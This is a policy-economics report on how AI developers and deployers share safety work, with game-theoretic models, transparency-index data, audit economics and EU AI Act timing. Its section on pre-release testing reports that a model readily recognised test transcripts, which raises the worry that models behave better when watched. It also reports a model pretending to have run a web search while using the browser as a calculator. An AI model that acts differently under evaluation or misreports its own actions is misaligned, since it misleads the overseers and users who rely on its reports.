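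Bagwell's theorem concerns *pure* equilibria, in which nobody chooses at random. A game in which the second player receives a noisy signal of the first player's choice has the same pure equilibria as the same game played simultaneously, if two conditions hold. The second player must have a single best reply to each choice by the first, and every signal must be possible after every choice. A test that only a careless developer could fail does not meet the second condition, because a failure would reveal carelessness.

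The substitutes model meets the condition on best replies, so it can show why the theorem holds. Suppose the deployer expects the developer to invest 0.2, the amount the developer chooses when it moves first and the deployer can see its investment. If the test result differs from 0.2, the deployer assumes the test is wrong and still invests 0.4. But if the deployer will invest 0.4 regardless, the developer does best by investing 0.3, not the 0.2 the deployer expected, so the first-mover outcome isn't an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is for each firm to invest 1/3, where neither wants to change.

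Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, object that this result depends on ignoring mixed equilibria, in which players choose at random with set probabilities. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, every such noisy game also has a mixed equilibrium whose outcome approaches the first-mover outcome as the noise shrinks. They also propose a theory of how rational players choose among equilibria, which selects this mixed equilibrium.

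A reduced version of the substitutes model has such an equilibrium. In this version, the developer invests either 0.2 or 1/3, the deployer invests either 0.4 or 1/3, and the test is wrong 5% of the time. In the mixed equilibrium, the developer invests the low amount with 95% probability. A good test result is then as likely to be wrong as right, so after seeing one, the deployer is willing to choose either amount. It invests 0.4 after every bad result and after 49% of good ones, which makes the developer's two options equally profitable. Average safety is 0.603, close to the 0.600 reached when the first move is fully visible. The pure equilibrium, with safety of 0.667, also exists in this version.

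Theory therefore leaves open how a developer would behave if its customers had good but imperfect tests. Most AI products also involve more than two firms. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) finds that with several leaders and followers, at least one of the outcomes possible under perfect observation nearly always remains possible when observation is slightly noisy. The exceptions are games with particular coincidences among their payoffs.

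Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions on 142 people at Humboldt University in Berlin. A first mover chose between an action that exploited its lead and the action it would choose in a simultaneous game. The follower then received a signal of that choice, which was right 100%, 99% or 90% of the time. Players changed partners each round.

| Signal | First movers exploiting the lead, first round | Last round |
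|---|---|---|
| Always right | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% right | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% right, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90% right, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

When the signal was noticeably unreliable, inexperienced first movers mostly failed to exploit their lead, as Bagwell's theorem suggests. With practice they learned to exploit it, because followers believed the signal. When it indicated that the first mover had exploited its lead, followers ignored it only 7.5% of the time. Huck and Müller suspect that results would fall between the two predictions if players had more than two options, as firms choosing a safety budget do.

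Other models of learning give less reason to expect a first-mover advantage. Schlag (2001) examined the noisy game under a wide range of learning and evolutionary processes and found that almost all of them allowed the equilibrium in which the advantage disappears.

### Why deployers test anyway

Suppose a test reveals exactly what the developer did, but the deployer has to pay for it. *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Vardy, 2004) shows that moving first then loses all its value in every pure equilibrium, however cheap the test. The deployer already knows there what the developer will do, so it won't pay to confirm it. A developer that expects no test can't influence the deployer.

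Morgan and Vardy (2013) found that in many standard games, if the second player incurs a small cost to see the first player's move, both players get the same payoffs as if the move were invisible. In their analysis, commitment regains its value when players are less than fully rational.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, doubt that the theorems describe real decisions. A test is worthless only if the follower is already completely certain what the leader did. If the follower is unsure about the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality, the test is worthwhile as long as its result could change the follower's choice.

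The first notes-assistant example shows how much a test of the developer's training might be worth. If the deployer thinks there is an 80% chance that the developer trained its model thoroughly, its best choice without a test is a light review, which earns it 8.8 on average. With a test that reveals the training, it can review lightly after thorough training and thoroughly after basic training, which earns it 9.2 on average. The test is therefore worth up to 0.4 to the deployer, but it would be worth nothing if the deployer were already certain about the training.

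Looking can still hurt the deployer if the developer expects it. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's example, two competing firms each earn 6 when the second can't see the first's choice. When both know that the second firm can see it, the first earns 7 and the second only 2. If the first firm thinks the chance that the second is looking is no more than two thirds, the only pure-strategy equilibrium gives both firms 6, even when the second does look.

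A deployer in this position would like to test models without the developer knowing, but that is difficult because developers know that a company selling to English clinics has to document its product's safety. The developer would also have little reason to believe a promise not to test, since a deployer that sells an unsafe product risks losing its business. Whatever the developer did, the deployer also needs to test for faults that its own fine-tuning introduced.

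### When the developer is paid for what others can see

Hiding the developer's work is much more costly when its fees depend on that work, as in Tsoy's model. In the example with ten deployers, the developer supplied 25 units of safety data and the firms spent a total of 62. If the deployers couldn't tell how much data the developer had collected, collecting more would not raise its fees, so it would supply only the baseline unit it gets for free. Each deployer would then add 9 units to reach the same safety level of 10, and total spending would rise to 90.

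Hiding the developer's work can also reduce safety. When a single deployer paid a fee of half the surplus, set after the developer had invested, the developer contributed 0.25 and the deployer 0.50. If the developer's work is hidden, the fee can't reflect it, so the developer contributes nothing and safety drops from 0.75 to 0.50.

A rule that makes developers publish how much safety work they did could therefore lower safety where deployers can replace that work with their own and the developer earns a fixed share of revenue. It could raise safety where the two parties' work is complementary, as with security, or where deployers negotiate fees that reflect the developer's work. Regulators and injured patients may need the information for other reasons, such as finding out what caused an accident.

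### Failures that are hard to trace

In December 2018, an automated machine at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The public record of the incident lists Amazon as the machine's operator but doesn't include the name of its maker.

The case comes from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and compared 1,901 of them with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to US investors. Its categories follow the EU's terms. If a hospital used a notes assistant, the hospital would be the deployer, the company selling the assistant would be the provider, and the model's developer would be the upstream provider.

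An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the record of every incident and identified the firm in each role where it could. A second model repeated the work on a 10% sample, and a human coder checked 100 incidents. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across three runs, kappa between the two models was 0.86 to 0.92 for who provided the system, but only 0.66 to 0.84 for who deployed it.

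Allmendinger and colleagues don't report how often the three roles belonged to different firms. Their main analysis leaves out upstream providers, and including them added 53 incidents. In these, a company that files reports for US investors had supplied a component of someone else's system, such as a general-purpose model. This figure is weak evidence of how common such cases are, because many developers, including OpenAI, are private and don't file these reports.

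A deployer can also learn little about its supplier's safety work from investor reports. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 58% of the incidents in which they provided the system, and before 24% of those in which they only deployed it. In a sample the researchers checked, almost half of the matching passages described the harm only in general terms or for another system. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

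### Sharing the reward for a joint result

Even when everyone knows which firms were involved, they may not know which one did too little. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that if a team's contract can depend only on the joint result, and the members divide all the revenue among themselves, no way of dividing it leads everyone to put in the efficient amount of effort.

The cost and revenue figures from Laufer and colleagues' model show why. Combined profit is highest when each firm invests 0.5, which brings safety and revenue to 1. If one firm secretly invests 0.01 less, it saves almost 0.01 in costs and revenue falls by 0.01. Nobody can tell which firm was responsible, so to deter both, the contract would have to cut each firm's pay by almost 0.01. These cuts would total almost 0.02, but the firms would have only 0.01 less revenue to share.

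An outsider can solve this problem by taking all the revenue if the product falls short of 1. If it reaches 1, each firm receives 0.5. A firm that expects the other to invest 0.5 will then do the same. A regulator that fined both firms whenever their product fell short would have a similar effect. However, both firms investing nothing is also an equilibrium. A private outsider would also profit from failure, which makes it a poor choice of inspector.

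Roland Strausz found in 1999 that partners can restore efficient effort without an outsider if they work in turn and each sees what the earlier ones did. With the same figures, the firms could agree that the deployer receives 0.25 if the finished product reaches 1 and nothing otherwise, while the developer keeps the rest.

This works like Nöldeke and Schmidt's option contract. The deployer just breaks even by finishing the work if the developer has invested 0.5, and loses money if the developer has invested less, so the developer does its share. A court only has to measure the finished product, because the deployer's reaction punishes a developer that invests too little.

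The contract fails if the deployer can't see the developer's work. If the deployer trusted the developer and added 0.5, the developer could invest slightly less than 0.5, miss the target and still keep the deployer's payment, earning almost 0.75. Even with full visibility, the contract requires an exact measure of safety, because a small measurement error could make the deployer abandon a product the developer had prepared properly.

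### Paying each firm along the chain

Visible effort can also make careful work cheaper to reward. In a 2006 study of production in stages, Eyal Winter found that paying later workers more than earlier ones can be best, even when everyone's work takes the same effort and matters equally.

Suppose a hospital group offers the compute provider, the developer and the deployer a bonus if a product has no serious failure for a year. Careful work costs each firm 2. The chance of a year without a failure is 20% if none is careful, 30% if one is, 50% if two are and 90% if all three are.

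| | Compute provider's bonus | Developer's bonus | Deployer's bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees earlier work | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 15.00 |
| Each firm sees earlier work | 2.86 | 3.33 | 5.00 | 11.19 |

If nobody sees earlier work, one careless firm lowers the chance of success from 90% to 50%. With a bonus of 5 for success, that 40-point drop reduces the firm's expected bonus by 2, which is just enough to keep it careful.

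If each firm sees the work of the firms before it, a careless compute provider discourages both of the others, because their care is no longer likely to earn them the bonus. The chance of success then falls from 90% to 20%, so a bonus of 2.86 is enough to keep the provider careful. A careless developer discourages only the deployer, so the developer needs a larger bonus. The deployer has nobody after it to discourage, so it needs the full 5.

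These savings depend on the firms' work being complementary. If the chances were instead 20%, 60%, 80% and 90%, the later firms would stay careful even if an earlier one was careless. Each firm would then need a bonus of 20, whether or not the others could see its work.

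## When one side knows the risks better

A bonus can persuade a firm to work carefully, but a deployer can't tell from the bonus whether a model is dangerous. The developer may already know, because it has seen the test results. This hidden knowledge can drive safe models off the market. It can also give a well-informed firm a reason to invest first, since its spending may convince others that safety work is worthwhile.

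### What each firm knows and what it publishes

A developer knows what data it used and how its model performed in tests. A company that sells a notes assistant knows which clinics use it and which mistakes clinicians correct. A compute provider sees how much computing power a customer uses but rarely knows what for.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best measure of what developers tell outsiders. It scores each company out of 100 on whether it publishes specific facts about how it builds its main model, the model itself and how people use it. This third edition was still the latest in October 2026, judging by an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

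The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports on another six from public sources. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their responses raised the average score by almost 10 points.

Even so, the average was only 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two companies share nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks.

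The fall in the average probably exaggerates the change in behaviour. Only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same, and some of the others became stricter. Four companies were also new to the index, and without their scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14, the average would have been about 49. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Seven of the nine companies covered in both years scored lower, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

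For a deployer, the details matter more than the average.

| Information | Companies that publish it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of tests of what the model can do | 12 |
| List of risks considered during development | 9 |
| List of safety measures added in later training | 8 |
| Results of risk tests, by the time of release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well the safety measures work | 3 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |

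A deployer can usually find out what a model does well, but much less often how it fails. Wan and colleagues suggest that good test results help sell a model, while publishing its risks could expose the developer to lawsuits.

The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, and they may score higher because these customers ask more questions. Yet IBM and Writer also report that they lack information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. A large deployer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement than the index shows, but a small one has less power to demand information. Direct requests can also go unanswered. When the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, ranked nine developers in 2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't respond to its survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures,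 Report Warns*.

### What tests reveal before release

A developer's own tests may also mislead it about how its model will behave in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem at OpenAI, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

They first checked how easily a model could recognise a test. They gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour in tests and in real conversations, and asked it to identify the tests. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. The format, such as an exam-style question, often revealed the test. This doesn't prove that the model behaved differently when tested, but if a model does behave better in tests, its developer will underestimate the risk.

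The researchers instead took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the new method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

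Predicting how often a model would misbehave was harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts for 20 types of misbehaviour were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was about 35. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulation and the real product.

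Deployers also have reason to be cautious, because even good forecasts for ChatGPT might not apply to their products. The main study left out business accounts and traffic from companies that connect their own products to OpenAI's models. A notes assistant would normally fall into the second group. Outsiders can run the same kind of simulation with public conversations, but less accurately. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.4 with an older public collection, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

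The developer therefore knows more than its customers but can still be wrong. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million will probably miss it, and neither the developer nor the customer will know about it at the time of sale.

### How unsafe models can drive out safe ones

In a 1970 article about used cars, the economist George Akerlof showed how hidden knowledge can ruin a market. Cars that turn out to be bad are called "lemons", and buyers who can't spot them won't pay full price for a good car.

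The same can happen with AI models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the models on offer are safe enough for clinical notes. A safe model is worth 10 to a deployer and costs 7 to develop, while an unsafe one is worth 2 and costs 1. If deployers could tell them apart, developers could sell both kinds at a profit.

If deployers can't tell safe models from unsafe ones, they will pay at most the average value, which is 6. Developers lose 1 on each safe model at that price, so they stop making them. Deployers then expect every model to be unsafe and pay only 2. Without proof of safety, safe models stay on the market only if they make up at least 62.5% of it, because the average value is then at least 7, the cost of making a safe model.

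Safe models disappear only in the next generation, because a developer that has already spent the 7 would rather sell at 6 than not sell at all.

A safe developer could try to prevent this by publishing its test results. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if sellers can prove their quality for free, the best will do so and buyers will take silence as a bad sign. The low scores in the Transparency Index suggest that these conditions don't hold for AI. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues explain why in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026). A developer that publishes its model's weaknesses gives useful material to competitors, regulators and people who might sue. Buyers also can't verify what a company publishes about itself.

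Investors also have difficulty assessing the risks. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. Of these, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

### What an audit can fix

Now suppose developers can pay for an independent audit. Passing costs 1 if the model is safe and 9 if it is unsafe, because the developer of an unsafe model must hide or repair serious faults.

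A certified model sells for 10, which leaves the developer of a safe model a profit of 2 after paying for development and the audit. The developer of an unsafe model would make no profit by passing the audit, but makes 1 by skipping it and selling the model uncertified for 2. Only safe models are therefore certified, so deployers can trust the certificate.

The audit works because it costs the unsafe developer more than the 8 it would gain from the higher price. But certification can waste money. If 80% of models were safe, deployers would pay 8.4 for any model, and safe ones would sell without an audit. Each safe developer would still buy an audit, because its profit would rise from 1.4 to 2. The two firms' average combined gain per model would fall from 2.6 to 1.8. The audits might still be worthwhile if they kept unsafe models away from patients, whose injuries these figures leave out.

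Real audits are sometimes wrong. Suppose, as before, that half of all models are safe. The audit costs every developer 1 and passes every safe model, but also some unsafe ones.

| Chance that an unsafe model passes | Do unsafe developers apply? | Price of a certified model | Profit on a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 10 | 2 |
| 20% | Yes | 8.67 | 0.67 |
| 30% | Yes | 8.15 | 0.15 |
| 40% | Yes | 7.71 | −0.29 |

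If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing the audit, its developer gains 8 from a pass but expects to gain 0.8, which is less than the audit costs, so it doesn't apply. Above 12.5%, applying becomes worthwhile for some unsafe developers, and deployers pay less for certified models. Above one third, safe models can't cover their costs and leave the market, as they did without an audit. This outcome is more likely if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, or if developers can retake the audit until they pass.

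An audit that fails safe models by mistake can do the same damage. Suppose unsafe models never pass, and deployers can't tell a model that failed from one that was never audited. If the audit wrongly fails more than a third of safe models, their developers can't expect to recover what they spent.

### Certificates for outcomes and for access

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose that independent certifiers judge AI systems by how they affect people in use, including whether those people benefit. Most current evaluations instead look at a model's answers under controlled conditions. Certifiers of a notes assistant might measure how many errors reach patients' records and whether doctors have more time for patients.

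Such a certificate would be harder for a model to cheat than a test before release. But evidence of outcomes exists only after someone has used the product, so the first deployers would have to go ahead without a certificate, and later ones would benefit from the first deployers' experience. The evidence would also concern one assistant in one setting, so it might be of little use in judging another product built on the same model.

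Williams and colleagues suggest a check that could start earlier. A developer would publish how often it expects its model to misbehave, then report the actual rates after release. Deployers could gradually learn whose forecasts to trust. They would still depend on developers to report results honestly, unless an auditor had access to the same data.

A certificate can also give its holder a right. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models AI agents that operate inside a person's account on someone else's platform, such as an agent that a doctor authorises to enter notes in a hospital's record system.

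If the platform can exclude any agent, the user and the agent's maker invest too little because of hold-up. If the platform must admit every agent, the maker has too little reason to prevent harm to the platform and other people. As a compromise, Zhang and Xu propose a public risk standard. The platform must admit an authorised agent that meets it and may refuse one that doesn't.

In their model, an agent's risk is

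K = ρ₀/(1 + ρ₁i),

where i is the maker's investment, ρ₀ is the risk without any investment, and ρ₁ sets how quickly investment reduces it. The certifier sees K plus a random error. If it wants to be confident in the result, it must demand a lower true risk than the official limit.

Suppose ρ₀ and ρ₁ are both 1 and the limit is 0.25. With a perfect test, the maker has to invest 3. If the test's errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the certifier requires an agent safe enough to pass 95% of the time, the true risk must be no more than 0.168, so the maker has to invest about 5. If the standard deviation is 0.1, it has to invest almost 11. A poor test therefore makes the same official standard much more expensive to meet, and some makers will stop applying.

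Makers that can reduce risk cheaply are the most likely to seek certification, so certification helps separate safer agents from riskier ones. Zhang and Xu warn that a needlessly expensive standard could keep out competitors. They recommend monitoring and liability to deal with unsafe agents that pass, and appeals for safe ones that fail. The model combines an agent's usefulness and its safety in a single investment, so it can't show whether a maker would sacrifice one to improve the other.

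### Showing what you know by investing first

A firm may be able to convince others, even without an auditor, by spending its own money first. Benjamin Hermalin's *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (1998) studies a team in which only the leader knows how much the team's effort will achieve. The leader wants everyone to work hard, so the others have reason to doubt an encouraging speech, but they have more reason to believe a leader who works hard first.

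To apply this idea to safety, suppose a developer invests x and a deployer invests y, each at a cost of half the square of its own investment. Each firm gains x + y if safety work is very effective for the AI model, and half as much if it is less effective. The two cases are equally likely, and the developer knows from its tests which one applies.

| What the deployer knows | Investments if very effective | Investments if less effective | Average combined profit |
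|---|---|---|---|
| How effective safety work is | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.875 |
| Neither the effectiveness nor the developer's investment | 1.00 and 0.75 | 0.50 and 0.75 | 1.781 |
| Only the developer's investment | 1.21 and 1.00 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.968 |

Each pair gives the developer's investment first. In the last row, the developer has to invest more than 1 to convince the deployer. If an investment of 1 were enough, a developer that knew safety work was less effective could also invest 1 and mislead the deployer into doing the same. It would earn 0.5, compared with 0.375 if it invested honestly. At 1.21, such a developer would no longer gain by misleading the deployer.

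The extra spending raises the firms' combined profit, because each firm would otherwise ignore how much its work benefits the other. Combined profit is even higher than when both firms know the facts from the start, which is also Hermalin's result for leading by example. The order of investment matters here only because of the hidden knowledge, which leads the developer to invest more when it goes first. In the earlier model of substitutes, going first led it to invest less.

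The outcome isn't guaranteed, because it depends on the deployer expecting the developer's investment to reflect what the developer knows about the risks. In another equilibrium, the developer invests 0.75 whatever it knows, so the deployer learns nothing from the investment and also invests 0.75.

### Experiments with an informed leader

Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund tested this kind of leadership with pairs of players. Each player had one unit and could keep it, for a payoff of 1, or contribute it. A contribution paid each player 0, 0.75 or 1.5, with equal probability, and only one player knew which. The table shows what self-interested players should do.

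| Return to each player | Choose at the same time | Informed player goes first | Both know the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither contributes | Neither contributes | Neither contributes |
| 0.75 | Neither contributes | Both contribute | Neither contributes |
| 1.5 | Only the informed player contributes | Both contribute | Both contribute |
| Pair's average earnings | 2.67 | 3.67 | 3.33 |

An uninformed player expects a contributed unit to return 0.75, which is less than the unit is worth, and so keeps it. But if the informed player has already contributed, the return must be 0.75 or 1.5, which average 1.125, so the uninformed player contributes too. The informed player can foresee this and so contributes even when the return is only 0.75.

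Their 2005 paper, *After You*, let the players decide the order themselves. The players mostly chose to contribute one after the other, and total contributions were higher than when both decided at the same time.

In *Leading-by-Example and Signaling in Voluntary Contribution Games* (2007), Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund compared games in which only one player knew the return with games in which both did. Having players contribute in turn raised total contributions and earnings when only the leader knew the return, but made no difference to either when both knew. This suggests that followers contributed because of what they had learned from the leader's move, not to repay the leader's generosity. It also fits the earlier experiments with known returns, in which generous first moves did little to increase the follower's contribution.

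The predicted earnings also show a drawback of full disclosure. When the return is 0.75, both players earn more if both contribute, but the second player would keep the unit if she knew the return. A developer that published every detail of its tests could similarly lose some of the influence it gets from investing first.

### When safety spending looks like a warning

A developer can lead in this way only if deployers can see what it spends on safety, and they usually can't. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM and Writer disclose what it cost to build their models. IBM puts the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the later stages of training and related experiments. This breakdown has no separate figure for safety.

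The developer must also gain more from investing when safety work is effective. Otherwise the deployer can't learn anything from the developer's spending. If the deployer's work can replace the developer's, a large investment by the developer may encourage the deployer to invest by showing that safety work is worthwhile, but it also leaves less for the deployer to do.

Deployers might even take the spending as bad news. A developer that spends a great deal on safety may be conscientious, or it may have discovered that its model is unusually dangerous. Suppose safety training costs such a developer 3 and saves it 4 in expected legal claims. It would do the training if deployers couldn't see it. If they could see it, took it as a sign of danger and paid 2 less for the model, the developer would lose 1 by doing the training, so making safety spending visible would reduce safety.

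Anthropic's Mythos model shows how a precaution can draw attention to a danger. NDTV reports that the company released it in April 2026 only to a few trusted organisations, because the model could expose weaknesses in computer security. In June, the US government barred Anthropic from releasing it to foreigners, and lifted the ban about two weeks later. The government may well have acted without Anthropic's precaution, since the underlying concern was the model's abilities. But another developer could conclude that openly treating a model as dangerous invites restrictions.

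A deployer would find the developer's spending easier to interpret if an auditor also reported the risk that remained afterwards. The deployer could then tell a dangerous model that the developer had made safe from one that was still dangerous.

Sometimes the deployer is better placed to lead. A hospital group may know from its own records that small dosage errors often harm patients, while the developer regards them as minor. If the hospitals visibly commit to expensive reviews of every dose, the developer has reason to believe the errors are serious and to work on them too.

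### What the AI models assume about information

In the model by Laufer and colleagues, revenue rises with the finished product's safety, which assumes that customers can judge how safe it is. If they can't, and pay the same price for any product, neither firm earns anything from safety work. Safety without a floor is then zero, and in that case adding a floor can't backfire.

Their result that floors on both firms can benefit everyone also depends on good measurement. A regulator has to assess the developer's model separately from the finished product. In the earlier example, the law required the developer to reach 0.5 and the deployer to reach 1. If a faulty test passed a model at 0.4, a deployer that trusted the result would add 0.5 and unknowingly sell a product at 0.9, below the legal minimum.

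Customers in Tsoy's model don't need to judge safety before they buy, because accidents cost the deployers money. But the developer's fee depends on how much its model saves each deployer, and both sides have to know that amount when they bargain. If several developers offered models of different quality and deployers couldn't tell them apart, the fee would reflect the average quality. The developers with the safest models might then leave, as in the market for lemons. This can't happen in Tsoy's main model, which has only one developer.

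In both models, a firm already knows how dangerous the AI model is and how effective safety work is, so when it sees an earlier investment, it learns only how much work remains for it to do. This rules out Hermalin's kind of leadership and the possibility that one firm's spending warns another of danger. The models' predictions about who will hold back are therefore more plausible for familiar problems, such as transcription errors, than for a new AI model whose faults only the developer has seen.

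## What makes an early commitment hold: laws, published policies and pledges

A developer can't take back money it has already spent on safety, but it can break a promise about future work. In the first notes-assistant example, the two firms earn 9 each if both work thoroughly, but either could earn 10 by doing the minimum while the other works thoroughly. A promise to work thoroughly holds only if breaking it would cost the firm more than 1, for instance through a fine, a lost contract or a damaged reputation.

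Laws, company policies and purchase contracts differ greatly in how much a party loses by changing its mind. They also bind different firms, and some bind them too late. If a developer promises a safeguard after its customers have finished their products, those customers can no longer plan around it.

### The order in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's duties on developers start more than two years before most of its duties on firms further down the chain. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the main dates, and its *General FAQ* gives the date for older models. High-risk systems are those whose errors could seriously affect people's safety or rights.

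| Date | Firms affected | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models | Duties begin for new models |
| 2 August 2026 | The same developers | The Commission can enforce these duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 | The same duties apply to the older models |
| 2 December 2027 | Firms that sell or use high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and credit | Duties begin |
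| 2 August 2028 | Firms that sell or use high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Duties begin |

Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Most must also document how the model works. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone develop biological weapons. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 basic calculations.

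These duties can begin before the model exists. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to estimate the amount of computation before the main training run, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate passes the threshold. A developer can't avoid the duties by pointing to its precautions, because the Commission classifies models by what they can do. The developer must keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use. This partly solves the problem of developers changing a model after deployers have built on it, because the legal duty continues through every update.

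### What developers must tell deployers

The Act requires developers to give documentation to firms that build products on their models. According to the European Commission, this documentation covers the model's intended tasks, the uses the developer allows, technical details, instructions for integration, and the type and origin of the training and test data.

The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can ask for a fuller file that describes the training process and computing resources. The Commission's list for deployers doesn't include what the developer spent on safety or how well its safeguards worked. The seller of a notes assistant could therefore learn what kind of data the developer used but not how often the model invents a dose. Developers of open-source models may be exempt from providing either file, unless their models pose systemic risks.

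Deployers can also help with enforcement by using a dedicated channel to report developers that break the rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office keeps the reports confidential, which matters to a small company that depends on the developer it is reporting.

### When a deployer takes on a developer's duties

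The Act doesn't settle who is responsible after a deployer modifies a model (Orrick, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, 2025). Under the Commission's guidelines, a deployer takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. Firms that can't find out the original amount use fixed thresholds instead.

Few deployers will come close to the threshold. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. A deployer that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and data. If the original model poses systemic risks, however, the deployer takes on all the duties for models with such risks, according to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

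The threshold measures the size of a modification, which is a poor guide to the harm it does. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung cite research in which cheap fine-tuning removed a model's safety training and fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened it. A deployer could do either while staying far below the one-third threshold.

The guidelines aren't legally binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. A developer and a deployer therefore have good reason to agree in their contract on who will test the modified model.

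A deployer can also take on new duties by changing what a product is for. For instance, a company that uses a general chatbot to screen job applicants becomes the responsible provider of a high-risk system. Freshfields explains that the chatbot's original provider must then supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The original provider can therefore move first and avoid a duty to help every later customer by adding one clause to its terms.

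### Which safety floors the Act resembles

Until December 2027, the Act looks like a minimum safety requirement for developers alone, which never lowers safety in the model of Laufer and colleagues. After that, it looks like a minimum requirement for both firms in the model, the arrangement that can benefit them both.

The comparison works only for risks that the law requires both the developer and the deployer to address. The developer's duty to reduce risk covers large-scale harms from the most capable models, not how fairly a model ranks job applicants. For an ordinary error in a recruitment tool, the developer must give its customers documentation, while the company that sells the tool must meet the requirements for high-risk systems. This is closer to setting a minimum standard for the deployer alone, which can backfire.

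A law risks backfiring mainly when it sets a level the finished tool must meet, such as for accuracy, rather than when it requires work from the deployer, such as human oversight. The high-risk rules include both kinds of requirement, but most require procedures rather than a measurable level of safety.

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes separate tests for providers and for firms that use the systems. A provider breaks the law if it designs a system for this purpose, or if the system can foreseeably produce such material without significant technical modification and lacks adequate safeguards. A firm that uses the system breaks the law only by using it to make the material.

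A provider therefore can't rely on its customers' good behaviour to make up for missing safeguards, and William Fry doubts that a clause forbidding misuse would be enough on its own.

### How firmly the law binds

The EU can change its own timetable. Its rules for AI in recruitment, credit and similar uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, which came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, postponed them to December 2027. Companies that had prepared on time paid for compliance more than a year before they needed to, so those that bet on a delay saved money.

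The EU postponed the deadlines because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates don't depend on when the standards appear, and advises companies not to expect another extension. Some may expect one anyway, because they have already seen a deadline move at the last moment.

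The amended law also gives firms a reason to launch early. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities are treated differently. A company could sell a recruitment tool in November 2027 and then avoid major redesigns to stay exempt, including ones that would make the tool safer.

Developers face large penalties. The Commission can demand information, inspect models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. If ignoring a duty saved that developer €100 million, that fine would deter it only if the chance of paying it was more than one in six.

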